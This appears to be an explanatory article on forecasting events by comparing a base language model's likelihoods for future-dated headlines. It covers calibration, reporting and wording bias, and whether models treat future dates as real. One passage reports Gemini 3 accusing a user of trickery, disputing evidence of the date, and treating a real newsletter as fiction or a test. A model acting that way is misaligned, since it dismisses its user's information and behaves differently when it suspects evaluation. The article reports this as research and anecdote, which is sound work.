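# Event probabilities from base-model likelihoods of future-dated news text

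## How the likelihood of a headline could serve as a forecast

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, with a far higher probability for "Paris" than for "cheese". People mostly use these programs to generate text one piece at a time, but the programs can also calculate the probability of a finished sentence. The sentence doesn't have to be about the past, so a model can also assign a probability to a news report dated two years from now.

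To forecast an event with two possible outcomes, a forecaster could write the headline a newspaper would print for each, put the same future date above both, and compare the probabilities a base model assigns them. If the first headline is three times as probable as the second, the forecast is odds of three to one, or a 75% chance of the first outcome. No published study appears to have run this comparison on a model and then checked the odds against what happened. The evidence for and against the method comes mostly from related experiments, many of them on exam questions.

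### Tokens, cutoffs and calibration

Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings, often whole words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the likelihood of the whole text. This product quickly becomes tiny, so people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token with probability 0.5 has a natural log-probability of −0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 has one of −4.6, so values closer to zero mean more probable tokens.

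A base model is trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Its training loss is the negative summed log-probability of real text, so the headline method measures the same quantity that training adjusted. Developers usually then turn the model into an assistant such as ChatGPT through post-training, in which they train it on sample conversations and reward the answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

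A model's training cutoff is nominally the date when its training data ends, but the data may include some later text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that most of that model's data ends in September 2021 and notes in a footnote that a small amount is more recent. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on prediction-market questions, excludes every question that resolved within a six-month buffer around the cutoff. A test that uses future-dated headlines needs a similar margin, because otherwise it may measure what the model remembers rather than how well it forecasts.

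A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Expected calibration error, a common measure, sorts forecasts into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and averages the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Someone who gives every coin flip 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who calls every flip correctly with full confidence. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower is better, and the second person scores 0, while forecasting 50% on everything scores 0.25.

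### Scoring a pair of headlines

The first step is to choose an event with mutually exclusive outcomes and a date by which the result will be public, such as an interest-rate decision. "Relations between the two countries improve" is unsuitable because newspapers could print that headline and its opposite on the same day.

The forecaster next writes the dateline, the line at the head of a news text that gives the date and often the place and the news agency. The forecaster then writes one headline per outcome, keeping the wording as similar as possible. Each extra token multiplies the headline's likelihood by another number below one, so a headline made by adding "not" to another usually has a lower likelihood for reasons unrelated to the event.

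Suppose the dateline is "LONDON, 4 November 2027" and the question is whether the Bank of England will cut interest rates that day or hold them. The example leaves out a rise, which would need a third headline. The numbers in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Headline reporting a cut | Headline reporting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| of | −0.2 | −0.2 |
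| England | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| cuts / holds | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| interest | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| rates | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| **Sum** | **−6.4** | **−6.5** |

The forecaster runs the model once on each text, dateline included, and adds up the log-probabilities of the headline's tokens. The dateline's tokens can be left out of the sum because the dateline is the same in both texts, so its probability would cancel. The sum for the cut is 0.1 higher, which gives odds of *e*^0.1, or about 1.105 to 1. The implied probability of a cut, meaning its share of the pair's combined likelihood, is therefore 1.105 / 2.105, or 52.5%. In general, if the two sums are L₁ and L₂, the first outcome gets 1 / (1 + e^−(L₁ − L₂)). With three or more outcomes, the forecaster raises *e* to each sum and divides each result by the total.

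Each headline has a probability below 0.2% because a newspaper could print thousands of other things under the same dateline. The forecast depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities.

A shorter variant scores only the word where the headlines diverge. In the example, "cuts" scores −2.1 and "holds" scores −1.5, which gives the cut a probability of 35%. The next token, "interest", accounts for the whole gap between this and the full score's 52.5%. It follows "cuts" more reliably than "holds", since the Bank might also hold a press conference or hold "rates steady". The one-word score for "holds" includes all of those continuations, even the ones unrelated to the decision. The full score penalizes "holds interest rates" for being one of several possible wordings. The two methods give different probabilities for the same invented event, and neither is obviously right.

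The other variant scores whole articles. An article can state the outcome clearly, with vote counts and quotations, while a headline may be ambiguous. But an article's log-likelihood is a sum over hundreds of tokens, so small differences in style add up. If two 400-token articles differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token, their totals differ by 20 nats, which means odds of nearly 500 million to one. Dividing by the length gives a less extreme figure, but that figure is no longer the probability of anything in particular.

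One way to avoid depending on the choice of headline is to have the model write many continuations under the dateline and count how many report each outcome. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use this kind of count for question answering in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They group answers that share a meaning and estimate each group's total probability from 50 samples per question. This method takes far more computing than scoring a headline, a person or a second model has to sort the texts, and 50 samples are too few to distinguish a 1% event from a 0.1% event.

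### Why not simply ask for a number

It is simpler to ask an assistant for a percentage, which researchers call verbal elicitation. Most research on forecasting with language models uses this method, and the results can be good. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on prompted models and news search that matched expert human forecasters on a public benchmark. The case for avoiding verbal elicitation is that assistants refuse to answer, hedge towards 50%, and round their estimates.

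Refusal is the weakest of these today. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked a range of assistants for percentages on the 2024 US presidential election, and some declined. One older model, Claude 3 Haiku, declined for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump, which would spoil any comparison between the two. Newer models vary in how often they refuse. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused some requests to produce a fact, often citing the year of the event, while two smaller Gemini models never refused. No model in that study refused to judge whether a given statement was true. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found almost no refusals from Anthropic's models or the Gemini 3 series on multiple-choice questions; these models lowered their stated confidence instead. Firm instructions also help. For *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), the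 blogger dynomight gave GPT-4 about 5,000 questions from the prediction site Manifold, using a prompt that demanded a number "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES", and GPT-4 provided one.

The complaint about hedging is older, and the evidence for it is messier. The best-known example is GPT-4's entry in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus between July and October 2023. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, scored it on 23 yes-or-no questions. Its Brier score was 0.20, against 0.07 for the median of the human crowd, and they could not distinguish it statistically from answering 50% every time. People have since cited this as a case of a model keeping its forecasts close to 50%. Schoenegger and Park tested that explanation and found that GPT-4's forecasts did spread out less around 50% than the crowd's, but the difference was well within chance. With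 only 23 questions, the test could have missed a real effect.

Later studies disagree about whether models' forecasts are too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues report that models give about 60% when they should give 85%, and that changing the prompt barely helps but a statistical correction that pushes forecasts away from 50% does. They think post-training is the likely cause but did not test it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) similarly found that most models gave lower probabilities than the betting market to outcomes that did happen, even when the prompt included the market's prices. But when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied a fixed push away from 50%, which would move a 70% forecast to about 81%, the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.152 to 0.154. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that the direction of the error depended on where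 the questions came from. Forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from the betting site Polymarket and underconfident on questions from an economic database. dynomight's GPT-4 answers were also overconfident, with events it put at 20% happening 35 to 40% of the time.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports overconfidence in all five leading models he tested, on 300 questions from the betting exchange Kalshi that resolved after the models' cutoffs. Part of this result is doubtful because GPT-5.2 must often have given its confidence in "no" when the prompt asked for the probability of "yes". It gave a figure below 50% only once, although just 40% of the questions resolved "yes" and 65% of its yes-or-no answers were correct. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction, so its errors are easier to interpret. Of the events it put below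 10%, 19% happened, and of those it put above 90%, only 70% did. A model that hedged would instead give probabilities too close to 50%. Training can also push forecasts to the extremes, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes one version of a model, rewarded for accurate forecasts, that drifted to probabilities of exactly 0 and 1.

So a stated probability may be distorted in either direction, depending on the model and the questions. Rounding is better documented. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer exam-type questions and give a confidence between 0 and 100. For every model, the three most common values made up at least 78% of responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. *Anthropomimetic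 Uncertainty* (2025) reviews linguistic research on how people use multiples of five as approximations, a habit that a model could pick up by imitating human writing. Dai and Wang did not test forecasts, but the same problem arises there, and token probabilities avoid it. It matters most for rare events, where the difference between 0.5% and 4% is important but a model may state both as 5%.

### What post-training does to calibration

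Putting the same verbal question to a base model might avoid the refusals, and perhaps the hedging, that come from post-training, but the available results suggest that it gives up most of the benefit of using a base model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed base models an exam question with a proposed answer and measured their confidence by the probability of the token "true", by a percentage the model wrote, and by a phrase the model chose from a scale of "very low" to "very high". For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the calibration error was 0.04 with the token probability, 0.52 with the written percentage and 0.34 with the phrase. In all six base models, the token probability was better calibrated than either form of stated confidence. This is the most direct evidence for reading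 probabilities off a base model instead of asking for them, though it comes from exam questions whose answers are already known.

The damage post-training can do to calibration first drew wide notice with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* plots the model's confidence in options A to D against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The report calls the base model "highly calibrated" and shows that calibration clearly worsened after post-training.

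Post-training also worsens calibration in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, using the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. The base versions had calibration errors between 0.04 and 0.10. The post-trained versions, in their normal chat format, had errors between 0.11 and 0.42, even though they answered more questions correctly. Removing the chat format closed only a small part of the gap. A forecaster who has only the post-trained weights therefore cannot restore the base model's calibration by leaving out the chat format.

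Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration beyond multiple choice, in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, while many post-trained versions were overconfident. In one family of models built on Mistral 7B, calibration stayed fairly good after training on sample conversations but became poor after the later stage that rewards preferred answers. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer also led to poor calibration on mathematics, even in base models. Headline scoring involves no such reasoning, which on this evidence helps its calibration, but the forecast also loses whatever the reasoning would have added.

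*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers a reason for the decline. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train models to score well on them reward confident guessing. Post-training may also make a model more sensitive to phrasing. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), rewording a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. This is another reason to prefer the base model for a method that compares two wordings.

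### Which models allow it

Scoring a headline requires a model that returns the probability of text the user supplies. The simplest way to get this is to download a model's weights and run it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Google's Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). Nakkiran and colleagues used older ones such as Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5. These are the base models with published calibration figures, and all remain usable in late 2026. Other open-weight releases may also include a base version.

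The method can't be used on many of the strongest models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their leading systems to the public only after post-training, through interfaces that return text and at most limited token probabilities. Dai and Wang say this closed access is why research on model confidence moved from token probabilities to stated percentages. A headline forecast in late 2026 therefore comes from a smaller or older model than a verbal forecast can use, usually with an earlier cutoff. An early cutoff does leave more past events for testing. Qwen2.5's is October 2023, so anyone can try the method on it with about three years of events whose outcomes are already public.

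## What the odds between two headlines measure

*Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* describes a language model's probabilities as an attempt to reflect how often each string of words occurs as a sentence. If one in every hundred sentences people speak is "hello", a good model of speech gives "hello" a probability of about 0.01. Likewise, a good model's probability for a headline estimates how often newspapers print it under a given dateline, whereas a forecaster wants to know how often the event happens. There are good theoretical reasons to trust a base model's estimates of what newspapers print, but inferring the probability of an event from them requires further assumptions.

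### Why training favors accurate text frequencies

The log-probability score used in training, or logarithmic score, is a strictly proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose a central bank cuts interest rates at 30% of its meetings. A forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7, or −0.611, per meeting. Hedging by always saying 50% lowers the average to −0.693, and exaggerating by always saying 10% lowers it to −0.765.

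The Brier score is also strictly proper, but in its general form it depends on the probabilities of all the outcomes that didn't happen, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 ten-token headlines. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the headline that appeared. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, explain that it is the only strictly proper rule with this property, apart from rescaled versions of itself. They also show that training on single tokens is enough, because a model with the right probability for every next token also has the right probability for every whole text, which is the product of those token probabilities. A model that perfectly minimized the training loss would therefore give each headline a probability equal to its frequency in the distribution the training text came from.

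No real model reaches that minimum, but a weaker argument doesn't require it to. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that puts 70% of its probability on one answer, counting all wordings of it, in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from the answer in those cases would lower the loss. If this adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over groups of answers exactly when no such adjustment would lower the loss. The argument depends on the assumption that training finds all the easy adjustments, which has only partial theoretical support.

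On their account, an adjustment is easy if the question alone predicts how the model's answers will divide between the groups. They tested this on school mathematics by training a small add-on to make that prediction for Qwen2.5 base models of various sizes. Where the add-on predicted well, the base model was also better calibrated. A headline should be among the easier cases, since it states its outcome within a few words.

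These arguments apply to text that resembles the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument requires that the loss can't easily be improved on any individual test set, which they find plausible when the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the training data. News from after the training cutoff isn't in that data, so a model's probabilities for it are extrapolations from earlier years, even if the model treats the future date as real, which is uncertain.

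The scoring argument also doesn't cover percentages that a model writes out. Training pushes the model's probability of writing "70%" in a forecast towards how often people write "70%" in similar contexts, whether or not the events they describe happen 70% of the time.

### From printed headlines to events

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, give a formal account of how text relates to the world. They treat each text as the work of a writer who believes the world is in some state *w*. The probability of a text *z* is then an average over states:

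p(z) = Σ p(w) × p(z | w)

Here p(w) is the probability that a contributor to the training text believes *w*, and p(z | w) is the probability that a contributor who believes *w* writes *z*. Merrill and colleagues use separate notation for the probability that *z* is true, because writers don't state every truth equally often.

The same reasoning gives a formula for headlines. Let *d* be a dateline, *e* an outcome and *h* a headline that reports *e*. If newspapers print *h* only when *e* has happened, then

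P(h | d) = P(e | d) × P(reported | e, d) × P(h | reported, e, d)

P(e | d) is the probability of the event, which the forecaster wants to know. P(reported | e, d) is the probability that the text under the dateline reports the outcome, given that it happened. P(h | reported, e, d) is the probability that a report of the outcome uses exactly this wording. Dividing one headline's formula by the other's gives the odds between the two headlines, which equal the event odds times a reporting ratio times a wording ratio.

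In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a newspaper prints one headline after each of 10,000 central-bank meetings. The bank cuts rates at 30% of the meetings and holds them at 70%. The newspaper reports every cut, but after half of the holds it prints something else. The forecaster has picked one wording that accounts for 20% of the reports of cuts and another that accounts for 5% of the reports of holds, perhaps because journalists also write "leaves rates unchanged" or "keeps rates steady".

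| | Cut | Hold | Share for a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings with this outcome | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| Headlines reporting it, in any wording | 3,000 | 3,500 | 46% |
| Headlines in the chosen wording | 600 | 175 | 77% |

An ideal model of this newspaper gives the chosen headlines probabilities of 6% and 1.75%. The odds are 3.4 to 1, so the implied probability of a cut is 77%, although the bank cuts rates at only 30% of its meetings. The difference between the headlines' log probabilities is the sum of −0.85 from the event, 0.69 from reporting and 1.39 from wording, so the choice of words affects the forecast more than the event does.

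Summing over all wordings removes the wording ratio and brings the figure down to 46%. Counting outcomes in sampled continuations approximates this sum. Such a count is calibrated only if the endings in the training text are representative of how such stories end, and here half of the holds are missing. Dividing the 3,500 reports of holds by the reporting rate of 0.5 corrects for this, giving the 7,000 meetings that ended in a hold and the true figure of 30%.

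The reporting rate has to come from a source other than the headlines. If the bank cut rates at 46% of its meetings and the newspaper reported 65% of all decisions, regardless of outcome, the same headlines would appear in the same proportions. A forecaster could avoid the problem by using text that is published after every decision, such as the bank's own minutes. The reporting ratio would then be 1, and the forecaster would only need to correct for wording.

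A constant bias is easier to correct for than one that varies. In the example, reporting and wording together multiply the odds of a cut by eight. If that factor were the same for every meeting, the forecaster could estimate it from past decisions and divide it out. It would also cancel out when the forecaster compares odds over time. Suppose the forecaster adds a paragraph about falling inflation above both headlines, and the odds triple. The implied probability rises from 77% to 91%, and if the factor of eight hasn't changed, the probability of the event has risen from 30% to 56%. Headline odds may therefore be better for estimating how much a piece of news should change a forecast than for making the forecast itself.

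The factor may well change, though, because what newspapers report can depend on what readers expect. Merrill and colleagues describe a writer who weighs information against effort, with p(z | w) proportional to exp(αI − c), where *I* is the information the text gives the reader, *c* is the effort of producing it, and α sets how heavily information counts. If a reader expects a cut with probability 0.3, news of a cut carries −ln 0.3, or 1.20 units of information, and news of a hold carries −ln 0.7, or 0.36. With α at 1 and equal effort, the writer is about 2.3 times as likely to report a cut that happened as a hold that happened.

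That ratio exactly offsets the event odds of 3 to 7, so the headline odds are even, as they would be for any probability of a cut. For α between 0 and 1, the headline odds equal the event odds raised to the power 1 − α, so the implied probability lies between the true probability and 50%. This calculation assumes that the writer's other options have the same total weight after either decision, and real editors have other motives. Still, it shows that headlines could contain almost no information about an event's probability even if the press were perfectly truthful.

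The formula is also valid only if newspapers print a headline only when the event has happened. Errors, satire and fiction break this condition, and they matter most for rare events. Suppose an event happens on one day in 1,000 and newspapers always report it, but an untrue report also appears on one in 1,000 of the other days. About half of all the reports are then untrue, and a forecaster who used the frequency of reports as the event's probability would get about twice the correct value.

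Even P(e | d) assumes that a news text with this dateline exists, so it is not quite the probability most people have in mind. The assumption makes little difference for London on the day of a scheduled rate decision. But a dateline from a village of 300 people is evidence that something unusual has happened there, so using P(e | d) to forecast a mine collapse in the village would give too high a figure, even after correcting for reporting and wording.

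### Calibrated on text but wrong about events

The 77% in the example is the correct probability that a headline picked at random from the 775 is about a cut. Further training on the same newspaper would not bring the figure down to 30%, because a model that gave 30% would be worse at predicting headlines. Adding the bank's complete record of decisions to the training data would not help either. A model could then give the right frequency of cuts when completing a table of past decisions, and still correctly assign 6% and 1.75% to the two headlines.

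This limits what the existing calibration results can show. Every question in Nakkiran and colleagues' trivia tests had a recorded correct answer, so no fact was left out for lack of a report. Their argument, applied to the newspaper, predicts that a base model's total over all wordings will match the 46% share of reports, and it gives no reason to expect 30%.

A model can be calibrated on text and still produce many false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a well-calibrated base model makes errors even if its training data contains none. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a similar bound that applies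 only to "arbitrary" facts, those whose truth the training data can't settle.

This kind of error doesn't count against a model used for forecasting. The training data can't settle the outcome of a future meeting either. If the chance of a cut is 30%, the model should generate "cuts" in 30% of its continuations and "holds" in the rest, even though many of those headlines will be false. A model that always generated the more likely headline would make fewer false statements, but its headlines couldn't be used to estimate the chance of a cut.

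A calibrated model can still be uninformative, like a forecaster who gives every coin flip 50%. Kalai and colleagues note that a model with no knowledge of the language, which gives every text the same probability, also passes their calibration test. Such a model would give each outcome in a pair 50%. They add that large training corpora contain factual errors, which base models may reproduce, and that unusual prompts can also cause errors.

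Real models also fall short of the ideal text predictor. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences about impossible events with sentences about unlikely ones. Under some conditions, all the models tested, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, did worse than chance at ranking the unlikely event above the impossible one. For example, they gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". A brake has more to do with cars than an explorer does, and the study was designed to separate this kind of relatedness from possibility. Similarly, a word that fits the topic may raise a headline's likelihood even when the event makes no sense.

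Such errors are hard to rule out because examples are scarce. Merrill and colleagues calculate how much text it would take to test whether one sentence implies another by counting how often sentences occur. Testing four-word sentences would take about 10^10 sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, but ten-word sentences would take about 10^17. Many headlines are about ten words long, so their probabilities can't come from counting and depend on how well a model generalizes. In 2022, Merrill and colleagues suspected that neural models of the time might not score rare text well enough for their test to work on natural sentences. Larger models may do better, but the headline method also relies on scoring rare text.

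### Whether the likelihood is the model's belief

Saying that a model "believes" a cut is 77% likely attributes a credence to it, which is the philosophical term for a degree of confidence in a proposition. Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that a model's output probabilities belong to tokens rather than propositions, so reading a credence from them requires a rule that connects the two. They examine several rules for a model that answers the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?"

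Setting the credence equal to the probability of "Yes" leaves out "sure" and "absolutely", which give the same answer. Adding up all the affirmative tokens includes them, but the totals for yes and no don't sum to 1, since the model also assigns some probability to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Dividing by the combined total of yes and no makes them sum to 1 but discards "probably" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the question. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities, so every rule depends on an arbitrary choice of phrasing.

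Headlines have the same problems. The 77% depends on one arbitrary wording for each outcome. The 46% comes from adding up wordings and dividing by the total, and it ignores headlines such as "Bank expected to cut rates", which are relevant to the question but don't report a result. A different city or news agency in the dateline could change either number.

Keeling and Street are more open to inferring a credence from repeated sampling, under certain conditions. One condition concerns the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. Halving it squares the odds between two tokens, so three to one becomes nine to one. They suggest keeping the temperature used in training, normally 1, and sampling from the full distribution. Even then, they found no explanation of why the frequencies of sampled answers should reflect a credence. Nakkiran and colleagues have since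 offered a reason for the frequencies to be calibrated, but a model could be calibrated without having beliefs, by imitating calibrated people.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, take a more permissive view, proposing an account of credence that assigns strength of belief from next-token probabilities alone. They argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences. They cite experiments in which a small network used a model's internal activations to predict whether statements were true, and did better than chance. They consider this evidence inconclusive because a model could contain information about truth without having anything that works as a degree of confidence.

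*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) argues that credences in language models attach to phrasings. It says that its wider case against pure language models would be refuted if one kept its credences coherent across a statement's paraphrases, translations and implications. Headline likelihoods are a poor way to run this test. If the forecaster replaces the headline for a hold with one used in 20% of reports of a hold, the implied probability of a cut drops from 77% to 46%. An ideal text predictor would show the same drop, because newspapers use one wording more often than the other. The drop is therefore no evidence that the model lacks a stable estimate of the event. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) avoids this confusion by using separate symbols for the probability of a phrase, a probability the model writes out, and the real-world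 category.

A forecaster doesn't have to settle whether models have beliefs. Keeling and Street acknowledge that someone who only wants calibrated estimates needs only an observable signal that provides them. In practice, though, a forecaster has no direct way to ask a base model about the event instead of the news report of it.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that could estimate the probability of an event, such as a rate cut, rather than that of a headline about it. Their main aim is a predictor that doesn't acquire goals of its own, but the design also separates claims from facts. It would store most text as a record that a certain source made a certain claim on a certain date, and treat the truth of the claim as a separate, unobserved variable. The design assumes that training will favor explanations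 in terms of facts over imitation of what people write, an assumption they say still needs empirical validation. They set out requirements for converting ordinary text into such records, but not a completed algorithm.

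## Whether a model treats a future date as real

The headline formula assumes that the text under the dateline is genuine news from that date. A base model's training data contains almost no genuine news from after its cutoff, but it probably includes novels, satire and planning scenarios with future dates. If the model treats "LONDON, 4 November 2027" as the start of another invented text, the odds between two headlines will partly reflect which events people like to invent.

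### Invented news with a future date

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, while discussing how to get useful research out of very capable language models. They consider having a model predict what researchers will have posted on a web forum by 2050. They compare a language model to a system that predicts camera footage, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns an event into training text: someone writes about the event, a crawler copies the page, and a developer filters the copies. A system trained on footage always predicts later frames from earlier ones, but a language model's training documents are not in date order, so it has to infer when each one was written. A printed date is evidence of this, but it can be wrong.

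A page dated 2027 may come from 2027, or someone may have written it earlier and given it that date. In the training data, practically every page dated after the cutoff is misdated or invented. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model will predict a "counterfactual present", a version of today's web in which somebody happened to write this page. They also give reasons a model might extrapolate instead. Training data usually covers many years, so a document from slightly later needn't look out of place. The model can't determine exactly when the collection stopped, and a developer may continue training it on newer text. On this reasoning, a model is more likely to treat a dateline as real if it falls a few months after the cutoff than if it falls ten years after.

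Their best guess was that the models of the time mostly simulated counterfactual presents. They tested this informally on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. When asked for a text from the future, the model tended to use "today" for the actual present rather than the future date. They also asked one of these models, text-davinci-002, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often labeled an excerpt inauthentic when the date was after 2022, even if it had accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date and nothing in the text pointed to a particular year.

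Hubinger and colleagues report several weaknesses in this test. The model's judgments didn't change steadily with the date, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed obvious signs of a false date. It accepted an article about the Democrats' success in the midterm elections in odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and an article about snow in New York dated July. They removed an example in which a future date in the prompt improved the model's answer, after further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real. They only "weakly believe" that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction.

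The test also differs from headline scoring because text-davinci-002 was a post-trained model and the question about authenticity is a form of verbal elicitation. A model could label a future-dated article inauthentic and still assign sensible relative probabilities to the headlines that might appear in it.

### What a mixture does to the forecast

A model can split its probability between a future dateline being real and being invented. Suppose 40% of the combined likelihood of an outcome pair comes from genuine future news, in which the first outcome has a probability of 0.3. The other 60% comes from invented news, in which the first outcome has a probability of 0.8, perhaps because it makes a better story. Ignoring distortions from wording and reporting, the implied probability is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6. The forecaster would call the event likely, even though the model gives it a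 probability of only 0.3 in genuine news.

These shares depend on the subject as well as the date. Suppose the model assigns a 40% chance that the dateline is genuine, but either of the two headlines is five times as likely to appear in genuine news as in invented news. Genuine news then accounts for 2.0 / 2.6, or 77%, of the headlines' combined likelihood, and the implied probability falls to 42%. Novelists seldom write about scheduled interest-rate decisions, so invented news may distort the probabilities of these decisions less than those of a war or a pandemic.

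The reading alone doesn't allow a forecaster to work backwards to the genuine estimate, because different mixtures produce the same number:

| Genuine share | Probability in genuine news | Probability in invented news | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

The first two rows also show that invented news can distort comparisons over time. If real developments raise the genuine estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 and the invented news stays the same, the implied probability rises by only 8 points. Comparing two dates cancels a constant bias in wording or reporting, which multiplies the odds, but not invented news, which is added to the genuine news.

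Hubinger and colleagues suggest making fiction less plausible by giving the model more context, such as coverage of the same story by several reliable sources or copies of a page from different days. A forecaster could similarly put a few routine stories under the dateline before the headline. But the added stories might favor one outcome, and the forecaster can't directly measure how much they have changed the mixture.

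### Newer models that dispute the date

Nobody appears to have repeated the authenticity test on a newer base model, but there are anecdotes about newer assistants. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. The model accused him of trying to trick it and kept disputing the date after he showed it news articles, images and search results. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when the same model edited a nonfiction newsletter about recent events, a summary of its reasoning described the newsletter as a "purely fictional scenario".

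This behavior seems to come mostly from post-training, though it looks like what Hubinger and colleagues feared. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team investigated it with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with different sets of sample responses. The model became confused about dates when the responses were written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from the training data of Olmo, an open model family. Using Gemini's responses only for the small share of prompts that mentioned dates was enough to cause the confusion. The base model was the same in each case, so its reading of dates can't by itself explain the difference.

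van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, reached a compatible result by a different route. They had base models complete phrases such as "The year is". The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model gave years averaging 2016, with a probability of only about 6% on each answer, although its training data ran to December 2023. After training on sample conversations, the model answered 2023 every time. The researchers then trained versions of the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model on conversations in which they had shifted all the years. With a shift of 200 years, it gave the current year as 2223.

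A base model therefore has no firm assumption about the current year, while an assistant learns one from its post-training examples. Gemini's refusals are weak evidence of how a base model would score a headline dated 2027, and so are the GPT-3.5 tests, since those models had also been through post-training.

### The year implied by verb tense

van Adrichem and colleagues also found a sense of the present in base models that doesn't depend on a direct answer. They gave the models the phrase "In 1960 there", changed the year, and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the present and future forms overtake the past forms serves as the model's implied current year. Across 13 base models with up to 20 billion parameters, this year differed from the end of the training data by an average of about 10 months. The pattern also held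 when they compared the log-probabilities of whole sentences that differed in tense, which is the same calculation as scoring two headlines.

The implied year comes from the training text. OLMo 2 trains first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller set of higher-quality text, and its implied year moved forward by two years between these stages. The year implied by counts of how often each year appeared with each tense also moved forward. Writers up to 2023 wrote "in 2027 there will", so the model also treats 2027 as the future.

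That alone doesn't support the objection. A person in 2023 would also complete "In 2027 there" with "will", and the phrase has no dateline to suggest it was written later. A closer test is to tell the model the date first. The researchers did this only with post-trained models, using the instruction "The current year is" followed by one of 351 years between 1900 and 2250. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained with such instructions gave the stated year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its tense changed at that year in only 1.7%. The year implied by its tense always fell between 2019 and 2030. Some larger models did better. The largest Qwen3.5 model tested, with 27 billion parameters, always gave the stated year and changed tense at the right point for 53% of the target years, but the 9-billion-parameter version changed tense correctly for only 1%.

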